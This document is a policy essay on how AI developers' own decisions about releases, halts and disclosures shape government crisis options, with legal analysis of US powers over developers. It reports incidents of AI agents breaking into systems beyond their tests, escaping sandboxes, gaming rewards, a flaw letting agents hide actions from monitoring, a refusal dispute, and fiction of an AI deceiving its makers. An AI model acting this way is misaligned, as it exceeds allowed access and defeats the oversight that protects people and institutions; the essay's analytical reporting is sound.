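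A developer loses control of a model when it publishes the weights. Anyone can copy the files and keep them in another country. Users with some skill can retrain the model until it stops refusing dangerous requests. If the developer later finds a serious problem, it can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. A government order to take down the original download page would not remove the copies.

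Customers often want models whose weights nobody can withdraw, because these reduce the risk of losing the service. Many Chinese models are open, so companies, universities and governments can run them on their own hardware. Prospect's *Trump’s Anthropic spat has made the case for AI sovereignty* (2026) expects this to attract countries that worry about American access restrictions. The next irreversible release could therefore come from a Chinese company, and Beijing would have to deal with the result.

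Publishing a model doesn't always harm stability, because if both sides can run it, neither has to fear that the other has it alone. Running the largest models still takes a lot of chips, and an old model becomes less dangerous as people repair the flaws it can find. But equal access to a published model does nothing about a stronger one that the developer is still using in-house, and publication gives criminals the same access as governments.

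### The staged release of Mythos

In early April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos and said the model was too dangerous to release publicly. The company warned of severe consequences "for economies, public safety, and national security" (quoted in Albergotti, 2026, *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*). Instead, it gave a selected group access under the name Project Glasswing. Prospect lists Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the Linux Foundation among the members, who could use the model to find and fix security flaws in their software.

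Anthropic offered to help the US government defend against the risks, but no licensing law required it to have its list of members approved, and the company decided for itself who would receive the capability first. Members could repair flaws in their software before anyone else with a similar model found them, while others had to wait. A Chinese bank that ran Linux would benefit once the repairs were public, but a Chinese company with its own software would get nothing.

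Governments then had to respond to a situation Anthropic had created. A dialogue between the United States and China on governing frontier models was up for discussion at the presidential summit in Beijing in mid-May, which The Cairo Review attributes primarily to Mythos. According to Prospect, Trump floated and then dropped an executive order that would have required developers to give the government 90 days to review a new model. The scheme he ordered in June is voluntary, with a review period of 30 days.

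On 9 June Anthropic launched Fable 5 for general use, after again judging for itself that the added safeguards were good enough. The government disagreed within three days and restricted access.

One can read the episode as evidence of restraint, since nothing would have stopped Anthropic from giving Mythos to everyone in April. Prospect, however, discusses "criti-hype", the scholar Lee Vinsel's term for criticism that helps advertise a product by accepting the company's claims about it. On this less flattering view, a warning that a model is too dangerous to sell is partly publicity. Albergotti also leaves open the possibility that Anthropic was wrong about the dangers.

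The National Security Agency's reported use of Mythos suggests that Anthropic's announcement of the model was more than publicity. Either way, the announcement put Mythos on the agenda of a summit before outsiders could judge how dangerous the model was.

### Why developers go on

In its safety policy, Anthropic explains its position by describing a collective action problem, in which parties who each act sensibly on their own produce a result they all dislike. It argues that if one developer paused to add safeguards and the others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. The developer that paused could also no longer do safety research on the strongest models.

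Whether this justifies going on depends on what the developer expects the others to do. Suppose it assigns a value of 10 to everyone pausing, 0 to pausing alone, and 6 to going on, whatever the others do. Pausing is then the better choice only if the developer thinks there is more than a 60% chance that the others will pause too, so a developer that sincerely wants a general pause may still go on.

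But if continuing while everyone else pauses is worth 12 to the developer, because it would capture the whole market, then continuing is the better choice however much it trusts the others to pause. Only a rule with penalties would change its decision.

Public statements by the American developers fit the first case better. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for a slower pace, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google supported him. But supporting a slowdown that nobody has agreed to yet commits them to little. Lawyers have also warned that an agreement among the big developers to slow down could count as an illegal restriction of output, InfoCom reports. Amodei wants an exemption from competition law for safety cooperation, while OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, thinks the companies don't need one.

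China is a harder problem for Amodei. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that it can be built safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that safe development was not possible.

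Amodei also thinks that a responsible company can pull the others towards better practices, and that it has more influence if it leads. He concedes that being ahead accelerates the whole field. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's race to build superintelligence draws others into it, and that this is a bad bargain if even Anthropic's safety standards are too low. This is a strong objection to the belief that rivals will go on anyway, because each developer bases that belief partly on the others' decisions to continue.

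Governments use much the same reasoning when they drop safety rules to stay ahead. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) disputes the assumption that a lead will last. He points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so gaining a few months does not justify giving up safeguards. This argument is persuasive for ordinary models but less so for automated research, because people who fear runaway progress expect a short lead to grow, and figures from before Mythos can't settle whether they are right. Fast catching-up is also a reason not to pause alone, since a developer that did so would soon lose its place.

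Developers also have financial reasons to continue. Anthropic went public in November in a record-breaking listing, and its shares later fell below their initial price of $83. Managers who delay a product now have to explain the delay to shareholders. Safety measures also take computing power away from training and serving customers. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

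Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or parts of its commercial lead for its mission. thezvi accepts that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't.

Anthropic's newest restriction shows how competition limits what a company will do alone. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. In the same essay, he recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*) and said that Anthropic might lengthen its own period over time. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% early that day, though one morning's trading is weak evidence that investors did not mind the restriction.

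### What the safety policies say about competitors

The pledge that Anthropic dropped in February 2026 did not depend on what competitors did. The promises that replaced it do.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from 8 July, contains two promises to delay development and deployment. Both apply to highly capable models, a category Anthropic intends to correspond to its threshold for automated research.

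The first applies if Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor is close behind. It will then hold back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

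Anthropic's promise to pause therefore also covers a case in which it does not lead. But it promises no delay in the situation that looks most likely in a crisis, where several developers are close together and nobody has strong evidence about everyone's safeguards. It says that it would "strongly consider" a delay then, and it clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

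This gap has mattered more since November, when Anthropic said it had met its automated research threshold. Anthropic defines that threshold by reference to fields where fast progress could threaten international security or rapidly disrupt "the global balance of power". Yet its promises to delay depend on what competitors are doing, and neither a government's request nor a crisis between two governments triggers them.

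In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends the change. He says Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, but accepts that the company had given people the impression of a binding promise. thezvi replies in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions.

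Anthropic also gave a practical argument for the change, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could oblige the company to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause, which gave it a reason not to declare this. A government may now get a more honest warning from Anthropic, but the warning no longer guarantees that the company will slow down.

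The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a similar clause. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It committed to first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and satisfy itself that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Constantin reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, so these terms may change.

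Under the current clause, a careless release by a Chinese company could loosen the rules at an American one without either government deciding anything.

Under the same framework, OpenAI decides how dangerous its models are. In September it placed GPT-6 Astra in the "Critical" category for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, this means the model can, with the right tools and access, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The classification requires stronger safeguards, which OpenAI also designs.

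OpenAI made a much stronger promise about competition in its 2018 charter. It said it would stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) before OpenAI did. The promise would typically apply once the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

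It is unclear whether OpenAI still considers itself bound by this promise. By late November 2026 it had released two more models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, as thezvi mentions in *AI #196*. These releases don't necessarily break the promise, because OpenAI decides whether a rival is close enough and careful enough to qualify. For the same reason, a government planning for a crisis can't count on the promise.

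In a more recent post, quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, OpenAI wrote that fully autonomous self-improvement should not go ahead until it is safe, and that the decision must depend on "informed democratic choices". This would still let OpenAI continue a great deal of automated research short of full autonomy without asking anyone.

### How far others already constrain the choice

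Many people would object that developers are less free than this account suggests. Large customers can go elsewhere if a model is unsafe or suddenly unavailable. Developers that rent computing power depend on cloud providers, and The Cairo Review suggests, in light of Amazon's reported part in the Fable 5 restriction, that these providers may become "quasi-regulators". It also mentions reports that several AI executives now believe officials expect early access to new models, even though the rules call it voluntary.

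This objection is largely right for releases through hosted access. After June 2026, no sensible American developer would launch a Mythos-class model without considering how Washington might react. Congress may formalise the arrangement. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar are working on a bill that would let the commerce secretary subject new models to safety tests before release, according to Reuters, cited by InfoCom.

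The constraints on training are weaker. Customers don't see a model that the developer keeps in-house, and a cloud provider earns money from a long training run, so it has little reason to interrupt one. Anthropic has acknowledged this gap. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the company said in its roadmap of 19 October that policies against dangerous deployment may need an added element on the pace of development, and it plans to publish a framework for this by 15 January 2027.

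Constraints that take effect only after a developer publishes a model's weights are of little use, because they can't bring the files back. Losing a customer or a cloud contract may punish the developer, and the prospect of that loss may deter it from publishing. Some constraints also depend on decisions by other private companies. When Amazon chose to alert officials about Fable 5, it influenced what the government knew and when it acted.

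## Decisions to stop or to disclose: halts, warnings and leaks

A developer can also surprise its government by stopping work or by revealing what its newest model can do. Officials may find out a few hours before the public, or at the same time, and then have to respond without having chosen the timing.

### How a halt forces or undercuts a government

Stopping a large project costs a company money, so people tend to believe the company has a reason. If one developer halts because of a danger, journalists and legislators will ask why the others are still training. The government then has to extend the halt to them or explain why it sees no need to. An article posted by the office of US Representative Ted Lieu mentions a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act almost immediately after OpenAI's August warning about its Astra model.

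A company can create this pressure on purpose. When Amodei announced in his November essay that Anthropic had put off its next big training run, he also proposed five principles for federal legislation. One would let a regulator ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

A halt hurts a government that wants to stay ahead of a rival, because it reduces the lead. It can also give away something the government meant to trade. Suppose Washington is about to offer Beijing a three-month stop at all the large American developers in return for inspections of Chinese data centres. A week before the talks, the leading American developer stops for three months because of a security problem. The Chinese negotiators may now prefer to wait, since they are getting part of the offer without agreeing to inspections.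 How large a part depends on whether the other American developers also stop.

### How much one company's halt delays a country

Suppose the leading developer is *g* months ahead of its nearest domestic competitor and halts for *h* months. Both companies otherwise progress at the same pace, and neither learns from the other. Capability is measured in months of progress, and the leader's level when the halt begins is zero.

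After *t* months, once the halt is over, the leader has reached *t* − *h* and the competitor *t* − *g*. The national frontier is the higher of the two. Without the halt it would have been at *t*, so the halt delays the national frontier by the smaller of *g* and *h*.

With a lead of one month and a halt of three, the levels are:

| Months since the halt began | Leader if it had not halted | Leader | Competitor | National frontier |
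|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| **1** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **2** | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **3** | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| **4** | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The frontier does not advance for a month, and then the competitor takes the lead. This puts the country one month behind schedule, while the company that halted is three months behind schedule and trails its competitor by two. In the example of the talks, Washington has therefore lost only about a third of what it had to offer, and it can still offer to stop everyone else.

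The assumption that both developers progress at the same pace matters most. If the leader progresses one and a half times as fast as the competitor, it regains first place seven months after the halt began, and from then on the frontier is the full three months behind where it would have been without the halt. A developer whose own AI speeds up its research might well be in that position, so the simple rule could understate how far its halt sets the country back.

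A competitor that copies the leader's methods or trains on the outputs of the leader's products may slow down when the leader does. But researchers who leave a halted project to join the competitor could speed it up.

A halt at a company that is not in the lead doesn't delay the frontier. If the top two developers both halt for three months and the third is four months behind the leader, the delay is the full three months.

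None of this measures safety. A halt may be worthwhile if the company repairs a fault that only its own models have, but it may do harm if a less careful competitor takes the lead.

### The halts of 2026

Most of the halts of 2026 followed incidents in which AI agents under test or in training got into computer systems they were not supposed to reach. OpenAI described its summer halts in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) and *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026). Anthropic gave its account in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026). Several of the halts concerned reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for success at tasks.

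| Developer and start | What stopped | End |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, July** | Frontier models in research clusters that could run code or use internet tools | Restarted piece by piece over the following weeks |
| **OpenAI, after the July incident** | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | After two weeks |
| **OpenAI, summer** | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | 28 August |
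| **OpenAI, 7 August** | Work on Astra that did not meet new security rules | Much of it still on hold on 18 August |
| **Anthropic, summer** | Cybersecurity tests of unreleased models; higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Tests and most training restarted by 31 August |
| **OpenAI, 20 September** | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 1 October |
| **OpenAI, 28 September** | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Astra 6.2 was out by late November |
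| **Anthropic, November** | Pre-training of its next model | January at the earliest |

The first halt was an emergency measure on 20 July, when OpenAI shut down a service it used for training because agents had compromised its research systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI then reviewed its research workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume. In August it acknowledged that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

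In September, OpenAI imposed a broader but short pause after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company then had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments and repaired the flaws they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's statement that training and internal use of the frontier models resumed on 1 October.

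OpenAI has ended its training pause, but it announced the restart only on 23 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported. For about three weeks, a foreign official relying on the company's announcements could have thought training was still paused. In a crisis, two governments might spend such a period negotiating over a halt that had already ended.

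OpenAI stopped the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Astra 6.2 followed within two months, so customers may have waited a while for a better model, but nothing suggests that the decision slowed OpenAI's research.

Anthropic had also slowed some of its work in the spring without telling the public. In February it threw away three days of training on an early version of Mythos after the model began to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and halted most new features. The public learned of these measures at the end of August, when Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after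 Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company was "now disclosing" slowdowns in parts of development and testing.

In November Anthropic delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei, its CEO, said no security incident prompted the decision (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). According to UA.News, smaller-scale research continues, which makes up some of the lost time, and Anthropic will extend the delay if its security is not good enough by January.

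The pause may delay Anthropic by less than six weeks. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had finished pre-training one generation of models and would now use its chips for the later stages, as it would have done anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out, since METR's data included three unreleased models. Another commenter replied that if the pause were a sham, an employee would probably expose it.

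According to the essay passage that StanislavKrym quotes, American developers are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, losing six weeks, with no offsetting progress, would use up roughly a tenth to a quarter of the American lead if Anthropic is in front and its nearest American competitor is at least six weeks behind. OpenAI's 11 days in September could have delayed the American frontier by at most 11 days.

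Anthropic also revealed information about its security when it explained that it needed time to improve the protection of the next model's weights. A foreign intelligence service could take this as a hint that the existing protection fell short of what the company thought necessary, and that a model might be harder to steal after January.

### Whether any government ordered them

The companies describe all of these halts as their own decisions, and no public evidence contradicts them. When OpenAI slowed work on Astra in August, a White House official said it had "voluntarily informed the administration" that it would delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). This wording suggests that the administration learned of the plan without asking for it.

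The government restricted the use of some finished models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to hold back part of its GPT-5.6 release and limit who could use which version, because officials judged the model about as capable as the ones they had already restricted. The restrictions applied only to access, so both companies could continue training. Whether the government could also legally stop training is a separate question.

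### Proposals to slow down together

By midsummer many people at the developers had concluded that one company halting alone was not enough. On 28 July, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including chief executives, published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately setting the pace of automated AI development.

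The signatories did not ask for a halt. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they argued that no company or country can slow things down alone. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi takes the letter as evidence that many employees expect automated research to accelerate soon and are terrified of what might follow. A Chinese analyst might conclude the same and start to worry about a runaway, although the signatories were trying to persuade Washington.

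Amodei went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development across the industry, and because the July incident at OpenAI had shown how a group of agents could attack targets that nobody had given them. He thought a similar but more capable group might take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

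He wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He argued that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it well. He wrote that pacing means giving companies enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators enough time to check, and that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

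His plan has three steps. First, each developer gives independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

The delay rule shows why Amodei needs the last two steps. If American developers are only a few months apart, none of them can delay the national frontier by a year on its own, however long it stops. If all of them stopped for 18 months while Chinese developers 6 to 12 months behind kept going at the same pace, the world's frontier would slip by 6 to 12 months, and China would then lead. Slowing down would lead to the same problem more gradually. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei's answer is to restrict China's access to advanced chips and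 protect American models from theft and distillation. Those measures might keep China behind for longer, but Beijing is unlikely to see them as a friendly start to coordination.

Evaluators inside the companies could at least tell governments whether a company had really halted. Altman promised that OpenAI would let them in too. By December, though, thezvi thought the companies were not giving evaluators the full access they had promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

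Any joint halt would also have to catch developers that cheat. Anthropic made this point in June, when two of its leaders wrote about a pause in which developers could verify that their rivals had really stopped. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes their condition that nobody should be able to use the slowdown "to jump ahead in secret". The paper *Coordinated Pausing* describes four ways to arrange such a halt:

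- Developers pause voluntarily, under public pressure.
- They agree with one another beforehand on when they will pause.
- They all pause if any model fails the tests of a shared auditor.
- The law requires them to run tests and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

In a crisis, the first of these would leave governments guessing when a halt might come. Under the others, officials on both sides could know the conditions for a halt in advance, if the developers or the law made them public.

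President Trump said on 26 September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and three days later he vowed never to "stifle" AI, CBS News and the Associated Press reported. OpenAI's training of its most capable models was paused on both days. Trump could not have offered that pause to China as a concession, because the decision to continue or end it was not his. He also could not truthfully have told Americans that no developer had slowed down.

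### Announcing a strategic capability

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" cybersecurity capabilities in Astra. It chose to publish that judgement the next day, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The administration knew by then that the release was delayed, but nobody has said how much notice it had of the finding.

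On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was the first model it placed in that category. It said that in one test, Astra broke out of a hardened web browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer. In another, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI was reporting to the software's maintainers. OpenAI said it would release the model soon but limit the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers at first.

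Foreign defence officials could read this as an announcement that the United States now had a machine for breaking into well-protected computers. When a government develops such a capability itself, it usually decides whom to tell and when. It might first repair its own networks and warn its allies, then privately tell its rival that only defenders would have full access and offer to report any accident.

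After a company publishes, the government has to do all of this at once. The rival's leaders need to respond visibly because their military and press have also read the announcement. If they denounce the model in public and then accept a private assurance, they may look weak at home. The American government also loses the option of saying nothing, which is sometimes the easiest way to avoid a quarrel.

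There is no evidence that the Astra announcement harmed relations. Later that month Trump received Xi Jinping in the United States, and the two governments agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. The announcement may have helped by giving them something specific to discuss. But the same post could have looked like a threat if it had come during a confrontation over Taiwan, for example, and OpenAI's framework does not require the company to consider that risk.

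### Warnings and leaks from inside

Employees' disclosures are less precise than official reports. Employees may know one project well but have heard only rumours about the rest, and confidentiality agreements can stop them from giving details. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous, complained about such agreements in an open letter. They argued that without effective government oversight of the companies, employees are "among the few people who can hold them accountable", as quoted in The Hill.

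When a warning is serious but vague, a government may have to ask the company for the facts before it can say anything, while the rival state is already asking whether the warning is true.

When information is leaked to the press, a source and an editor choose the date, and they may not know that talks are under way. A leak is also hard to correct, because officials reveal what they knew if they confirm part of the story, and a second document may prove them wrong if they deny it.

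In November Axios reported that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity would safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Amodei disputed the reporting and rejected the idea, as Lotz recounts. An American reader may see this as an argument among engineers, but a Chinese official who believes that Anthropic is close to self-improving AI could see it as evidence that people at the company intend to give up control. No American diplomat could reliably say what those employees believe.

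Private talks between governments are especially vulnerable to leaks. Suppose Washington has quietly told Beijing that an American model behaved dangerously, and the two are working out how to verify that it has been shut off. If a newspaper prints the story, Chinese leaders may have to explain why they kept the danger from their public, and American legislators may accuse the president of sharing secrets with a rival. Both governments then have a reason to end the talks, even though the danger has not changed.

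### A leak in fiction

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, includes such a leak. It describes the consequences in useful detail, though as fiction it is not evidence.

In the story, an American company called OpenBrain has an AI that does most of its research. Its safety staff find signs that the AI is working against them. A whistleblower leaks their memo to the *New York Times*, and the public first learns that the model exists from the paper's front page. Allied governments are angry that they had seen only older models. European leaders demand a pause, and Russia and China join them. The White House, already nervous, sets up a committee of officials and company managers to oversee OpenBrain. It tells the public that the company had been out of control, which makes the government's new authority look like a solution.

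The story is a thought experiment about how a leak can turn a private disagreement into a problem for several governments on the same morning. In it, China gains a public argument for a pause just when the American government most needs time to find out whether the memo is right. Officials also have to choose a form of oversight before they understand the model.

The events of 2026 give some reason to doubt that the reaction would be this fast. After a summer of public incidents and warnings, the main American responses by the end of September were the incident channel with China and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with the large companies. Amodei notes that the accord recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators. But none of the real warnings described a model deliberately deceiving its makers about its successor, as the fictional memo does.

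### The case for disclosure

Public disclosure can embarrass a government, but if a developer keeps quiet, neither the American nor the Chinese government may learn of a danger in time. American officials depend largely on what developers choose to show them, and Chinese officials see less. In July, OpenAI's public account of its incident led Anthropic to check for similar incidents. According to KTVU, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 of its test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations. Anthropic might not have checked if OpenAI had told only the White House.

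Developers in rival countries could also learn from each other's disclosures. A Chinese developer that reads how an American model escaped a test environment can check its own systems, and Beijing has as much reason as Washington to want that check done. A government that hides a dangerous incident risks its rival discovering it later and suspecting that the concealment was part of a plan.

People who report software flaws tell the maintainers first and publish once a repair exists, a compromise that might work here. OpenAI did this in October with a flaw it had found in Brotli, a widely used compression tool. The safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems that month, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI had told them it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards,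 but The Straits Times notes that they had not verified the repairs.

A developer could give its government a few days' notice before announcing a strategic capability or a halt, which would be enough time to warn allies and call Beijing. The notice period would need a fixed end, because officials who dislike the news are likely to keep asking for delays and, unlike with a software flaw, there is no patch to wait for.

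Such an arrangement helps only if the company reports the problem. Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test in May 2026. Google disclosed this on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* had asked about it.

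## What a government can order a developer to do

Developers decided for themselves when to report most of their incidents in 2026. A government that needs more than a developer volunteers can try to order it to supply a model or computing power to government agencies, to restrict other people's access to a model, or to stop training. American officials have several legal tools for the first two, though some are untested. No statute plainly authorises them to stop a training run.

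### The limit set by Youngstown

A president can't order a private company to do something just because national security would benefit. The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, American steelworkers were about to strike, and President Truman feared the army would run short of weapons. On 8 April 1952 he told his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled six to three that Truman had no such power.

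No statute authorised the seizure. Congress had provided other ways to deal with the dispute, but Truman had not used them, partly because his administration thought them too slow. In 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes and decided against it.

Judges still use a scheme from Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in the case. A president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised the action and weakest when the action contradicts what Congress has decided. If Congress has been silent, the result is uncertain and depends heavily on the circumstances. A president who wants to stop a training run therefore needs a statute that covers it, or has to hope that judges will accept an emergency as a substitute, which they did not do in 1952 even though American soldiers were fighting abroad.

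An unlawful order can be in effect for weeks before a court strikes it down. In 1952, Commerce Secretary Sawyer held the steel mills for nearly all of the 55 days between Truman's seizure order and the Supreme Court's ruling against it. A developer that obeyed a legally doubtful order to halt work for the same period, and then won in court, would still have lost almost two months of work.

### Orders to supply under the Defense Production Act

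The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the main American law for commandeering, which means compelling a company to serve the state's purposes while it stays privately owned. Title I of the Act contains two relevant powers, and *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains how each might apply to AI.

Under a government priority order, Anthropic would have to serve the military's requests before those of its other customers, but it would be providing the product it already sells. Agencies regularly use this power, including for software, and few lawyers question it. An order can take effect within days, and disobeying one is a crime.

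The other power is broader. The president can make a company accept a new contract, and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires. The government used this power to ration copper and aluminium during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, who found that presidents had barely used the allocation power since Korea.

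The government's legal position is weakest when it orders something the company doesn't make. Some agencies think they can demand new products, but the act does not clearly authorise this. The Commerce Department's own regulations normally allow a company to refuse an order for an item it does not supply. The Supreme Court has also become sceptical of officials who claim vast powers based on vague wording.

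According to the Congressional Research Service paper *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must also find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government can't otherwise get it without seriously disrupting the civilian market. This is easy to show for copper but harder for model weights, which a developer can copy at almost no cost. The president would do better to argue that the chips needed to run the models are scarce.

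The Defense Production Act is in force, but most of its powers will lapse after 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it again. After that, a president could not issue a new priority order in an AI crisis. Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) records that Congress had already moved the expiry date from 30 January 2026 to 30 September. A stopgap funding law, which President Trump signed on 2 September, moved it to 11 December; the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) contains the text of the extension. In October, Trump used the act to support petroleum production, as Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026) describes.

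A House committee voted 41–0 in April for a bill that would extend the act by five years and narrow Title I. The president could then use Title I only after a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. This restriction would not delay a determined president for long in an AI crisis, because presidents declare national emergencies themselves.

### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

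In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the Pentagon 180 days to make all its AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic's contract did not allow this because it ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that fire without human involvement, terms the Pentagon had agreed to.

On Tuesday 24 February, Hegseth gave Amodei until Friday evening to drop the restrictions, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*. If Amodei refused, the Pentagon would either use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to adapt its model, or cut ties and declare the company a supply-chain risk.

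These threats are hard to reconcile, because a compulsory order would have implied that the military could not do without Claude, while a supply-chain designation would have implied that Claude was unsafe to keep using. Claude was then the only AI model in the military's classified systems, and a defence official told Axios that "we need them and we need them now".

Whether the Defense Production Act would have worked depended on what Hegseth demanded. If he wanted the same model without the contractual limits, the government could argue it was buying an existing product on new terms. Anthropic could reply that it sold no such product to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government here.

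An order to retrain Claude to stop refusing certain tasks would have been harder for the government to defend, because the result would look like a new product. Anthropic could also have argued that the government was forcing it to express values it rejected. The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one such request, but the FBI was relying on a weaker law than the Defense Production Act.

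Anthropic kept its restrictions, and the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, chose to exclude the company rather than compel it. On 3 March, Hegseth barred Anthropic's products from the department's supply chain, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) recounts. He invoked two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

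| | Military supply-chain law of 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| **Court** | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| **Early ruling** | 27 March: blocked the designation for the time being | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
| **Source of the risk** | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
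| **Main ruling** | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the government, by two votes to one |
| **Status in November 2026** | Permanent injunction in force | Exclusion in force; Anthropic's request for a rehearing pending |

The San Francisco court found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. The D.C. Circuit disagreed about the motive, holding that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of anything Amodei or his colleagues had said in public.

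The appeals judges relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Anthropic had also objected that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the majority found this fear reasonable. The majority did not require the government to show that Anthropic meant harm. According to Steptoe, the dissenting judge would have.

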